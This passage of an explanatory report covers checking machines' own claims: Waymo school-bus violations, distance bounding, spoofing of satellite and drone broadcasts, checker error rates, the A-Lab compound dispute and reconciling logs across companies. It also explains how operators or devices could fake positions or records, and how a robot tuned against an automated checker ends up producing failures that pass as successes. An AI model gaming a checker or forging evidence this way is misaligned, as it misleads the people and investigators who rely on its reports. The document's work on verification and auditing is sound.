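Human drivers account for nearly all the violations in Austin. The district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the cameras, and Waymo's 25 tickets are well under 1% of the total. Judging which kind of driver is safer also requires knowing how often each kind meets a stopped bus. Waymo's cars would be doing much worse than average if they made up 0.1% of those encounters, and much better if they made up 2%.

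Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the company's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the United States and that he was confident they did so better than humans. His statement includes a rough number of encounters but no violation rate for the cars or for human drivers. An outsider would need both rates, from the same streets and counted the same way, to check his comparison.

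Pickford instead compares repeat tickets. About 98% of drivers who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo kept receiving them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because its many cars meet far more buses than any individual driver does. But all the cars run software from the same developer, which can correct them all at once, so it is fair to expect the company to learn from its first few tickets.

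### A second case in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old girl outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and she reported minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video from a school surveillance camera as well as from the car. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign and ran into the road between that vehicle and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and it hit her with its front right and stopped almost immediately.

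The video seems to have improved the official description of the crash. When NHTSA (2026) opened an evaluation five days after the crash, it described her as running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later described the SUV as waiting in a queue of traffic at a stop sign. The difference matters for judging what a careful driver should have expected.

Waymo says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the braking but does not give an impact speed. An investigator could check Waymo's claim if a fixed camera had clearly filmed the last metre or so. At 30 frames a second, a car travels about 9 cm between frames at 6 mph and about 21 cm at 14 mph. The investigator could measure those distances against road markings or the known length of the car.

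Waymo also says that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. No camera can confirm this estimate, because it describes something that did not happen. A critic would have to examine the model's assumptions, including the imagined driver's speed before the girl appeared.

### What a clean record proves

Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March 2026 concerns the narrowest of three quantities:

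- citations, which the police issued and the company received
- observed violations, which appear on video or in some other record
- all violations, including those that nobody noticed

Waymo's recall report dates the first known case of the defect to 22 September 2025, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. The company found this case through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. The Austin district, by contrast, had months of video of earlier violations before anyone looked for Waymo's cars in it.

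Even an absence of observed violations means little unless the checker knows how many times a violation could have occurred. Suppose each encounter with a stopped bus has the same probability p of a violation, and the encounters are independent. The probability of seeing no violations in n encounters is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

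p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a record with no violations would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound.

If a checker observes 100 encounters without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 3%. With 1,000 such encounters, it falls to about 0.3%. These figures illustrate what a checker could conclude from a clean record of each size, and are not estimates of Waymo's performance. A fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week could still average up to three violations a week without contradicting the second bound.

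The checker must count only the encounters that a camera observed, not every encounter in the operator's records. If the cameras would catch only 80% of violations, the upper bound on the violation rate for 100 encounters rises from 3% to about 3.75%, because a missed violation looks the same as an encounter without one. Austin's coverage is unusually good because every bus has cameras, though a dirty lens or a faulty trigger could still cause them to miss a violation.

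The assumptions behind the bound can fail in other ways. A hundred encounters at the same bus stop on sunny mornings are weak evidence of how the car behaves in rain or darkness. A software update that affects how the car treats buses changes p, so the count should restart after each one. The summer break adds months to the period "since March" but hardly any encounters.

The number n therefore matters at least as much as the zero. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but that count would still come from the operator. Stop-arm cameras could provide an independent count if the district kept footage of the Waymo cars that stopped correctly. The cameras are installed to catch offenders, so nobody has much reason to keep that footage unless an investigator asks for it in advance.

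Sensors on school buses also record only what happens near the buses. Austin's city government tracks a wider range of problems with autonomous vehicles and had logged 230 by March 2026, from collisions to blocked traffic. Bystander videos fill some of the remaining gaps. On 1 March 2026, a bystander filmed a Waymo car blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and the video also shows a police officer moving the car within two minutes of arriving. Such footage can establish that an event happened, but not how often similar events occur, because bystanders film what is striking.

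### Checking a position by radio

Where no camera was watching, a radio exchange can test a machine's claim to have been in a particular place. The method, called distance bounding, relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Suppose the owner of the office building in the parcel example installs a fixed radio, or anchor, in the sixth-floor corridor. The check works as follows:

1. The anchor sends the robot an unpredictable challenge and starts a timer.
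2. The robot calculates a reply that depends on the challenge and on its secret key.
3. The anchor stops the timer when the reply arrives and checks that the reply is correct.
4. It subtracts the time the robot needed for processing and converts the rest into a distance.

The robot's distance from the anchor is at most

c × (t_round trip − t_processing) / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 30 cm per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). The division by two is there because the signal travels out and back. If the round trip takes 1,200 nanoseconds and processing takes 1,000, the net travel time is 200 nanoseconds and the robot is at most 30 metres away. An error of one nanosecond in the timing changes the result by 15 cm.

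Processing time is the weak point in this calculation. If the robot has a faster chip than the anchor assumes and needs only 900 nanoseconds, it could be 45 metres away and still pass as being within 30. In 1993, Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed making the timed reply so simple that it takes almost no time. The anchor sends single random bits, and the robot immediately combines each one with a secret bit it has already fixed. A distant robot could answer early only by guessing the anchor's bits, and its chance of guessing 20 correctly is about one in a million.

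The result is an upper limit on distance, because a robot can delay its reply to seem farther away but cannot seem closer than it is. The check can therefore support the claim that the robot was near the sixth-floor anchor, but not that it never went near the fifth-floor anchor. The operator could hide a visit to the fifth floor by switching the radio off or slowing it down.

A limit of 30 metres also covers about eight storeys above the anchor and eight below if each storey is 3.5 metres high. To tell adjacent floors apart, the anchor would have to resolve about 3.5 metres, or 23 nanoseconds of round-trip time. Walls and reflections can lengthen the signal's path, which makes the limit looser but still valid.

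Several anchors narrow the position down. For example, a robot in a 40-metre corridor with an anchor at each end might be 10 metres from anchor A and 30 metres from anchor B. To appear 25 metres from A, it can delay its reply to A. But it would also have to appear 15 metres from B, which is 15 metres closer than it really is, and it can't make light travel faster. The same reasoning works in two dimensions for a robot inside a triangle of three anchors, because any false position inside the triangle is closer to at least one anchor than the robot really is.

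This protects against a single radio faking its position, but not against several radios working together. An operator could place a second radio with the same key near anchor B, so that each radio answers the anchor it is close to. The operator could also unscrew the robot's radio and leave it in the corridor. The anchors establish only where a device holding the key was. Linking that key to the robot's body requires separate evidence, such as a camera or a seal. The anchors also cannot show whether the parcel was on the tray.

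### Satellite navigation and drone broadcasts

Outdoors, a delivery robot or car usually calculates its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites at known positions. A stronger fake signal can make the receiver calculate the wrong position, and ordinary civilian signals carry no cryptographic proof of origin that the receiver could check.

Europe's Galileo system has offered authenticated navigation messages to everyone since July 2025. The satellites send short codes along with the data and release the key for checking them about half a minute later, when it is too late for a forger to use it. The receiver can then confirm that the navigation data came from Galileo unaltered. But an attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a slight delay, which leaves the data intact but changes the arrival times the receiver uses to calculate its position.

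Signal authentication helps an honest receiver detect a forged signal, but it does not protect an outside party, such as an insurer, against an operator that alters the position after the receiver has calculated it. A signed reading from a protected receiver would make such changes harder, although an operator that has the hardware could still feed the antenna a signal recorded elsewhere.

A partial remedy exists for drones because many must broadcast their position to anyone nearby. Under the US Remote ID rules, a drone transmits an identifier, its position, altitude and speed, the time, and the location of either its control station or its take-off point. It sends this information at least once a second over a radio link that a mobile phone can receive. A homeowner could log these messages and later show that a drone had broadcast a particular identifier and reported that it was hovering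 over the garden at 2:07.

The position in the homeowner's log came from the drone itself. The American rules do not require a digital signature on the message, so someone with a cheap transmitter can imitate a drone that isn't there. An operator can also switch the broadcast off, though this breaks the rules. The message does not show whether the drone released a parcel.

Having several receivers helps, as it does with anchors. If their clocks agree closely, the times at which the same message reaches them can be used to locate the transmitter. A difference of one microsecond means the transmitter was about 300 metres closer to one receiver than to the other. The calculated position comes from the receivers' own measurements, so it can contradict the position in the broadcast. Ordinary phones don't keep time accurately enough for this, so someone would have to install dedicated equipment.

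### Vehicles that check one another's messages

Some cars also broadcast their position, speed and direction to nearby vehicles, typically up to ten times a second. The digital signature on each message shows that it came from a radio enrolled in the system, but a car with a compromised computer or a broken position sensor can still sign a false position.

The receiving car can check whether another vehicle's reported positions match its reported speed. If the vehicle reports a steady 15 metres a second, it should move about 1.5 metres between messages sent a tenth of a second apart. A jump of six metres means that at least one of the values is wrong. The receiver can also reject a position beyond the range of the sender's radio or one that places two cars in the same space. A sender can still pass all these checks by carefully inventing a smooth path for a car that does not exist.

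False messages are harder to pass off when the receiving vehicle checks them against its own sensors. If a message reports a stopped car 20 metres ahead and the radar detects an empty lane, the message is probably false. The receiver has to account for blocked views, because a lorry may hide a real car from its sensors. Vehicles can reduce this problem by sharing maps of the areas they observe to be empty or occupied.

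*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested that approach. Simulated attackers tampered with shared sensor data to add or remove objects and succeeded in more than 86% of cases. Honest vehicles detected 91.5% of the attacks by comparing maps of occupied and empty space, with a false-positive rate of 3%. The method requires an honest vehicle with a view of the disputed area, and there may not be one on a quiet street at night.

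Remote attestation could also show whether the sender was running approved software, provided the last check was recent.

Saved messages from a neighbouring car are useful to an investigator mainly when that car has a different owner and kept its own sensor data. A second car from the same operator may share the first one's faults, but footage from a passing motorist's dashboard camera can contradict both cars' records, even if its view is worse.

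## Inspecting whether the reported task was done

A corridor camera can confirm that a delivery robot reached the sixth floor, but not that it delivered the parcel. To check that the job was done, someone has to inspect the result, such as the delivered parcel, a weld or a powder. An inspector can often do this without any access to the robot, but has to know beforehand what counts as done.

### Turning a task into a checkable claim

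"Deliver the parcel to the sixth floor" is too loose to check. It leaves open how near the door the parcel must be, whether a crushed box counts, and when someone should look. The two tests that *Task-State Governance* applies to on-screen agents, for the intended change and for what should have stayed the same, combine into one condition:

task complete = (observed state satisfies desired state) and (observed state satisfies preserved facts)

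On a screen, the desired value is usually exact, such as a meeting at 3 p.m., and a fresh screenshot is easy to get. A check of a physical result must also specify a tolerance and the time by which the evidence will be gone. The values below are illustrative, except for the 50% threshold, which comes from a real laboratory.

| | Parcel | Weld | Chemical synthesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required end state | The customer's parcel outside office 612 | A continuous, crack-free joint between two steel plates | A powder containing the target compound |
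| What must not have changed | The parcel's contents, the lift door | The shape of the plates, nearby cables | The purity of the stock chemicals |
| Tolerance | Within 1 metre of the door by 2:10 | At least 6 mm thick, plates within 2 mm of flat | Target above 50% of the weight |
| When the evidence goes | When anyone picks the parcel up | When painters or other parts cover the joint | When someone uses up the powder or it reacts with air |

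An inspector can also check a weld too early. Hydrogen trapped in some steels can crack a joint a day or two after welding, so an inspector who approves it within an hour may describe its current condition correctly but be wrong about whether it will hold. A visual check covers only the surface, and finding a gap inside the joint requires ultrasound or X-rays.

The parties should agree on all these values before the job starts. Afterwards, each of them knows which tolerance would suit it.

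### Checks by the robot's own software

In robotics, execution monitoring software compares what each action should have achieved with what the sensors show. *RobAuditor* (Kenghagho, Weibel and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for a robot that tests medical products for sterility. The robot handles needles, flexible tubes and transparent containers, all of which are hard for it to see and grip, and a mistake could harm patients.

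The robot sends RobAuditor a trace of its actions, movements and sensor readings. RobAuditor replays the trace in a simulated copy of the laboratory and stores the combined record. The robot's control program or a person can then request a check on whether a particular action succeeded, even after the job is over. In response, RobAuditor selects checking programs that suit the action, the object and the available sensors. One program checks the grip on a canister using joint positions and camera images. Each program returns a yes or no, a confidence level, an explanation and sometimes a recovery plan, and RobAuditor merges the answers.

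In the example settings for a grasp, touch sensors have a weight of 0.4 and movement measurements 0.38. An assessment of whether the grasp was feasible also counts, with a weight of 0.3 against 0.7 for the check on success. Combining the two is reasonable for a robot deciding whether to continue, but an investigator should keep them separate because an easy grasp can still fail.

RobAuditor also depends on the robot's own trace of its actions. If the trace mislabels an action, RobAuditor's record may contain the same mistake. Kenghagho and colleagues planned a mode that would infer actions from the robot's movements and sensor data alone, but they had not yet integrated the software for it. For an outsider, the most useful feature is probably being able to retrieve the evidence behind an answer, such as the camera image from just after the robot put a canister in its tray, and check the answer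 against it.

### Judging success from images

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can do a similar job without a separate program for each action. The checker gives it pictures from before and after the delivery and asks whether a parcel has appeared outside office 612. The same model could check a weld or a table setting. If the building's owner uses it with the building's own camera, the verdict also doesn't depend on the operator's sensors or software.

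The model can misread a picture, and the picture may not show whether the task was done. For example, even a better model couldn't tell from a photograph of a closed box whether the box is empty.

A single accuracy figure for such a checker can be nearly useless. If 90% of deliveries succeed, a program that always answers "yes" is 90% accurate but never catches a failure. A buyer needs to know both the share of failures the checker accepts and the share of successes it rejects. The developer should measure both on tasks like the buyer's, with realistic failures. A parcel left at office 621 instead of 612 in poor light is much harder to detect than one that is missing from an empty corridor.

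Photographs are also common proof when a person does the errand, such as a courier leaving a parcel on a doorstep. An AI agent that hired someone for an errand would have difficulty checking such a picture, since it couldn't go and look. The person paid for the photograph chooses what is in the frame and can pick the parcel up again afterwards. Requiring the photograph to include something unpredictable, such as a handwritten code the worker received two minutes earlier, helps a little. The worker couldn't submit an old photograph unchanged, but could add the code with image-editing software. Camera signing makes that edit detectable, but doesn't show that the parcel stayed there.

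### How many accepted reports are false

The reliability of a checker's approval depends on both its error rates and how often the robot fails. Suppose a robot reports 1,000 completed tasks, of which 900 succeeded. A checker that catches 80% of failures and wrongly rejects 5% of successes accepts 855 true reports and 20 false ones, so 2.3% of the 875 accepted reports are false.

In general, if f is the share of reports that are false, m the share of false reports that the checker misses, and r the share of true reports that it rejects, then

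false share of accepted reports = f × m / (f × m + (1 − f) × (1 − r))

The same checker gives very different results with a better or worse robot:

| Tasks that succeeded, of 1,000 | Accepted | False among the accepted | Rejected | True among the rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 980 | 935 | 4 (0.4%) | 65 | 49 (75%) |
| 900 | 875 | 20 (2.3%) | 125 | 45 (36%) |
| 500 | 575 | 100 (17%) | 425 | 25 (6%) |

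Three quarters of the rejections are mistakes with the best robot, so an insurer that refused to pay on every rejection would mostly be refusing over jobs done properly. With the worst robot, nearly all rejections are correct, but about one in six acceptances is wrong.

A second checker with the same error rates would cut the false acceptances from 20 to 4 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but it would also raise the number of true reports rejected from 45 to about 88. If both checkers look at the same photograph of a closed box, they will miss the same empty boxes, and the second may catch almost no additional false reports.

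The 80% can also fall over time. If the robot's developers use the checker's verdicts to improve the robot, they will first fix the failures the checker detects. A growing share of the remaining failures will then look like successes on camera.

### Random re-inspection

The remedy is to send someone to look at a random sample of the results. If 10% of an operator's reports are false, the probability that n inspections find at least one false report is

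1 − 0.9ⁿ

With 30 inspections this is about 96%. The figure assumes that the inspectors don't make mistakes and that the operator can't predict which jobs they will visit. The safest way to prevent such predictions is to draw the sample after the operator has submitted its reports. That leaves little time in the parcel case, because the parcel may be gone within minutes.

Thirty inspections are enough to expose an operator that often files false reports, but not to measure its rate of false reports precisely. If 3 of the 30 inspected reports turn out false, the best estimate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

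False reports are also harder to find once an automated checker has removed the obvious ones. If inspectors sample only the 875 accepted reports, of which 2.3% are false, 30 visits have about a 50% chance of finding a false one. A 95% chance requires roughly 130 visits. Sampling the accepted reports is still worthwhile, because an operator who investigates only the rejections will never learn how many failures the checker misses.

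Sampling is unlikely to catch a single falsified report. If an operator falsifies one of 1,000 reports, 30 inspections have a 3% chance of including it. If that report concerns the one job in which someone got hurt, the checker needs evidence about that job.

### The A-Lab dispute

An inspector can also have the result in hand and still be unsure what it is. The best-documented case comes from the A-Lab, a robotic chemistry laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

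The team took its targets from computer predictions by the Materials Project, a database of materials, and cross-checked them against similar data from Google DeepMind. AI models proposed recipes. Robots then weighed and mixed powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms, so each compound gives a fairly distinctive pattern of peaks. Software picked out the compounds likely to be present, then adjusted a calculated pattern until it matched the measured one, a step called Rietveld refinement.

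Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon objected to the analysis on social media. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data, which he argued confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes the new data as evidence that the compounds had the right ingredients.

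Palgrave then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University for a full re-analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They went through 43 compounds, the original 41 plus two that needed human help. In seven of these, the target made up less than half of the product. Among the other 36, they found problems with all but one:

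| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 |
| --- | --- |
| The calculated pattern fits the measurements very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence for the predicted ordering of atoms, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound is already known | 3 |

(Some compounds have several problems.)

Most of the dispute is about ordering, meaning whether two metals in a crystal occupy their positions in a regular pattern or at random. The ingredients and proportions are the same either way, so confirming them doesn't show which version was made. The Materials Project represents every compound as ordered, so its list of predicted materials can include an ordered version of a compound that chemists have known for decades in its disordered form.

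The compound Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example. The predicted structure, with magnesium and nickel in a regular arrangement, should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured diffraction pattern has none. The crystal's repeating unit measured 4.203 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 4.214 for magnesium oxide and 4.172 for nickel oxide. That is about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms to each nickel atom. The powder, which people had reground and reheated after the robots' attempt, seems to have had the right proportions but not the regular arrangement that would have made it new.

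In other cases X-rays couldn't show whether the predicted compound had been made. Tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays almost equally, so the predicted compound of lead, tin and antimony has nearly the same pattern as a known disordered one. Leeman and colleagues fitted the data with the known compound plus tin oxide. They argue that anyone claiming a new material must show that it fits the measurements well and that known materials fit them less well. This rule would suit physical inspections generally, because a photograph consistent with a robot having delivered an item may be equally consistent with a receptionist having carried it up.

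The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, so their data were poorer than the A-Lab's, and they did not claim that their own fits were definitive. They called the robots' work impressive. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, also thought the approach "worthy of high-level publication", but she noted that many of the patterns from supposedly different products were identical.

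### The journal's correction

*Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* on 19 January 2026, removed one compound that had mistakenly been in the training data, leaving 40 reported successes among 57 targets. The researchers also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed this work. The re-analysis supported the laboratory's conclusion for 36 of the 40 compounds and was inconclusive for the other four. These 36 are not the same set as the critics' 36, which excluded the compounds that made up less than half of the product and included two that needed human help. The researchers also wrote that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. A copy of the corrected article in the PubMed Central archive still gives 41 of 58 in its one-line summary.

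The correction and the critique can both be right about many of the compounds because they define success differently. The corrected article counts a target as made if the product is either the ordered version or a partly disordered one, so a disordered powder can count as a success. Leeman and colleagues consider that same powder a known material. When the ordered structure matched the data poorly, the A-Lab team had in some fits substituted a disordered one, which the critics describe as changing the prediction to suit the data. Much of the argument might have been avoided if the original paper had stated clearly that either version would count and that "new" meant new to the software.

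The two groups still disagree about the quality of the evidence. Leeman and colleagues judged half of the 36 fits too poor to rely on. Szymanski and colleagues say that, in each of their 36 successes, they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. Szymanski and colleagues had the original data and their reviewers had seen the objections, so their correction is probably the better guide to what the powders contained. But they were checking their own claim, and they re-analysed the same X-ray patterns without taking new measurements. Even by their count, X-rays alone left one in ten of the laboratory's reported successes unconfirmed.

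Nobody in this dispute doubted that the robots had weighed, heated and measured the samples, so a signed log of every movement would not have helped resolve it. *MatOS* (2026), which describes software for running materials research, similarly concludes that records of autonomous work still need independent scientific verification.

### Later work on the same compounds

Other researchers have since supported the critics on ordering. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) describes software that searches for known disordered relatives of a predicted crystal. Of 35 compounds that the A-Lab had reported as made, 22 had such a relative in the literature. The software found the same relative as Leeman and colleagues in 16 of those cases. The 22 include some that the critics had identified by hand, so the count isn't fully independent. The comparison also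 involved no new experiments.

At least one other group has made a compound on the A-Lab's list of targets. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a 2024 paper on the synthesis and structure of two barium compounds, one of which has the same composition as an A-Lab target. The 2024 paper's title stresses the importance of choosing the right structural model.

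A later synthesis campaign reported its results more carefully. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports on 16 samples. Seven contained the target, two contained a different crystal form of it, and seven were failures. The paper also compares the nine products with earlier literature. Three were nearly identical to compounds that databases already listed as made, and three more had similar structures on record. Only three had no structure in the main database of known inorganic crystals, and for one of those the team found an earlier paper reporting its synthesis. Reporting only "nine out of 16" would have been accurate but would have left out these differences among the products.

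*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robotic science, recommends counting attempted, reported and confirmed compounds separately, and confirming compounds with independent measurements of a different kind. Szymanski and colleagues themselves suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry in future laboratories. Mass spectrometry identifies which elements are present, so it would help with impurities more than with ordering. Neutrons scatter differently from X-rays, so they can distinguish some elements that X-rays can't.

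The A-Lab makes several grams of each product, which is usually plenty for another laboratory to test. Keeping part of every powder in a sealed container would cost very little and would let outsiders take new measurements instead of arguing over the old ones.

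## Combining evidence held by several companies

Both sides of the A-Lab dispute argued over one set of measurements from one laboratory, whereas the evidence about a disputed parcel delivery is scattered among the four companies and the recipient. An investigator has to match the different names these parties use for the same things, align their clocks, work out which records should exist, collect them and resolve the contradictions. Normally no party is responsible for the complete record. Each company keeps what it needs to run its own part of the delivery, and the building's owner may never have heard of the company that supplied the AI model.

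### Matching names

The same delivery can have a different name in every system, as in this invented example:

| Party | How its records identify the delivery |
| --- | --- |
| Recipient | Order 88213 |
| Operator | Job 417, robot "porter-2" |
| Model provider | Request 5f0c, under the operator's account |
| Machine provider | Robot serial number RX-0931 |
| Building | Lift session "porter-2"; corridor footage from 2:05 p.m. |

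Only the operator's fleet server, the computer that assigns jobs to robots, connects these rows. If it lists the wrong robot for job 417, the investigator will request the wrong robot's lift session and fault codes. Those records will be genuine but unrelated to this parcel.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews about 80 sources on how to identify AI agents and finds that no single standard covers an agent's whole lifecycle. It separates four things that people call an agent's identity: the trained model, the agent as configured with its instructions and tools, the particular running process, and the authority it has from a person or company. The paper is about software, and a robot also has a fifth, its body. The same model may plan for thousands of robots at once, and an operator can move job 417 to a second robot when the first one's battery runs low. An investigator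 therefore can't tell from the model version which robot was in the lift.

The model provider's log may not help either. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to call a service, and that only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. With a shared key, the provider can see that the operator's account asked for a plan at 14:02, but not which robot the plan was for. Nor is there a deployed standard for checking authority that is passed along a chain, such as when a customer instructs an operator, whose AI model instructs a robot, which calls a lift.

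A simple improvement would be to issue a random job number when the customer places the order and have every system store it. The records would then be easy to find without the operator's help. But the number, like the session name in the lift's log, would not prove which robot was in the lift.

### Aligning clocks

An ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day and about 50 seconds a month. A clock set by hand may be minutes off from the start.

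A message and its reply reveal the difference between two clocks. Suppose the robot sends the lift a request at t₁ by the robot's clock. The lift's clock reads t₂ when the request arrives and t₃ when the reply leaves, and the robot's clock reads t₄ when the reply comes in. The lift's clock is ahead by approximately

offset = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

Computers use the same calculation to set their clocks over the internet. If the four times are 14:03:10.0, 14:04:40.1, 14:04:40.3 and 14:03:10.4, the two differences are 90.1 and 89.9 seconds. Their average gives an estimate that the lift's clock is 90.0 seconds ahead. The two messages spent a total of 0.2 seconds in transit, so the estimate is wrong by at most 0.1 seconds, however that time was split between them.

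One message in one direction is not enough to separate a delay from a difference between two clocks. In the forum example with the floor labels "L03" and "L3", the recorded times of the robot's request and the lift's message were about five and a half minutes apart. An investigator can't tell from those two times alone how much of the gap was waiting.

A corridor camera does not exchange messages with the robot, so the investigator needs a physical event that both the camera and another system recorded. If the footage shows the lift doors opening at 14:05:20 and the lift's log records them opening at 14:04:50, the camera's clock is 30 seconds ahead of the lift's.

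Shared events also limit how far an operator can shift a time in its own log. If the building's records show the robot leaving the lift at 14:05 and getting back in at 14:10, the operator can't plausibly claim that the tray tilted at 14:12. It could still claim 14:06 when the tray tilted at 14:09, unless a camera or another outside record covers those minutes.

### Finding and collecting the records

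Before asking anyone for files, an investigator should follow the planned route and list the records each step should have left. For the parcel, the list would include the request to the model, the lift call, the door events on both floors, the corridor footage, the motor current when the tray tilted and any exchange with remote assistance. An investigator without this list might not notice if an operator handed over only the files that supported its account.

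The list should also show when each holder deletes its records. If the building overwrites footage after a week and the operator keeps server logs for six months, the verifier should collect the footage first.

According to *RODEO* (Groshev and Castelló Ferrer, 2026), the investigator is likely to find that organisations run robots from different vendors through proprietary systems that don't communicate with one another. The logs are likely to be on a vendor's server or the robot's own disk, often in a form that people can change or delete.

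The investigator should get each file directly from the party that created it. If the operator forwards a copy of the lift's log, the operator could have altered it, so the investigator should compare it with the building's copy. Files in incompatible formats have to be converted, but the investigator should keep the originals, because a conversion program can round the times or drop a field that later turns out to matter.

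Some of the records will probably contradict each other. Suppose the robot's log says it left the lift at floor 6 at 14:05, while the lift's log shows its doors opening at floor 5 at that time and at no other floor for the next ten minutes. At least four explanations are possible, and each predicts something else that the investigator can check:

- The two systems number the floors differently. Other trips that day will then show the same difference of one floor.
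- The robot's map was wrong. The parcel may be on the fifth floor, and a barometer on the robot would have recorded a smaller drop in pressure.
- The lift session belongs to another robot. Some other delivery will then be missing its session.
- Someone edited a log. The edited log will not match a hash lodged before the edit.

Counting the records that show "6" would be a poor substitute for these checks, because several of those records may be based on the same wrong map.

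### Putting odds on the delivery

Even after these checks, the investigator may have to decide how strongly the remaining records support the claim that the parcel was delivered. Suppose that four out of five disputed deliveries of this kind turn out to have arrived. The odds that this parcel arrived are then 4 to 1 before considering any other evidence. The odds for all deliveries would be higher, because a complaint is evidence that something went wrong. The 4 to 1 odds already account for the complaint, so the investigator shouldn't count it again.

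Each record multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(record, if the parcel arrived) / P(record, if it did not)

Say the robot's video shows a parcel outside office 612, and that such a video is 10 times as likely after a real delivery as after a failed one. The lift's log shows the doors opening at floor six during the robot's session, which is 5 times as likely after a real delivery. If the two records are independent, the odds become

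4 × 10 × 5 = 200 to 1

or a probability of 200/201, about 99.5%.

The video and the lift log are independent if a misleading video does not make a misleading log more likely among failed deliveries, and an accurate video does not make an accurate log more likely among successful ones. They may not be independent if both pass through the operator's fleet server. A server that confuses two robots could file another robot's video and lift session under job 417, which would make both records misleading.

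Assume for simplicity that real deliveries always produce both a video and a lift log record that support them. If the video wrongly indicates a delivery in 100 of 1,000 failed deliveries, a supporting video multiplies the odds that the delivery happened by 10. If the lift log does so in 200, a supporting log multiplies the odds by 5. If these errors are unrelated, both records mislead in about 20 of the failures, or one in 50, so together they multiply the odds by 50.

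Now suppose the server's mix-ups account for 80 of the failures, and both records are wrong in each of them. The video is then wrong in 20 other cases and the lift log in 120 others, and about 3 of these overlap by chance. Both records are therefore wrong in about 83 cases, or one in 12. Together they are worth a factor of only 12, although neither record has become less reliable by itself.

| Evidence | Odds of arrival | Probability | Chance of error |
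| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the complaint | 4 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Robot video alone | 40 to 1 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Video and lift log, independent | 200 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Video and lift log, same fleet server | 48 to 1 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| The same, plus an independent corridor camera with a factor of 5 | 240 to 1 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Treating the two records as independent makes the chance of error look about four times smaller than it is. Once the investigator has the video, the lift log strengthens the evidence by a factor of only 1.2. Adding a camera that does not depend on the server, even a mediocre one, more than makes up for the lost strength.

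A dishonest operator can weaken the evidence more than a faulty server can. If an operator faked both records after every failed delivery, the records would provide no evidence that a delivery had succeeded, and the odds would stay at 4 to 1.

In practice, the factors have to come from past failures whose true outcome someone has established, for example by random re-inspection. A hundred such failures would give a rough idea of whether the errors are related, since both records should mislead in about two cases if the errors are independent and about eight if they are not. Few investigators will have even that many, so giving a range is safer than reporting 99.5%, which is more precise than the data would support.

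### Shared faults and missing logs

Reliability engineers have a standard shortcut for common-cause failure called the beta-factor model. If each of two similar sensors fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures comes from a cause that hits both, then the chance of both failing is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 5%, this is about 0.06%, roughly six times the 0.01% that independence would give. Most of it comes from the first term. Adding a third sensor of the same kind would only lower the chance of losing them all to about 0.05%, because the shared cause would disable it too. A different kind of sensor with a different owner is usually a better use of the money.

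A missing record can also change the odds. Suppose the building has no record of the robot's lift session. Assume that half of all failed deliveries never reach the lift, and that the lift's system loses 2% of its records. The record will then be missing for 2% of successful deliveries and about 51% of failed ones. Their ratio, 0.04, turns odds of 4 to 1 in favour of arrival into about 6 to 1 against.

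If the lift loses 30% of its records, a missing record is much weaker evidence of a failed delivery. The record is missing after 30% of real deliveries and 65% of failed ones, and there is still about a 65% chance that the delivery arrived. An investigator therefore needs to know how reliably a system keeps records before drawing conclusions from a missing one.

### How many witnesses are enough

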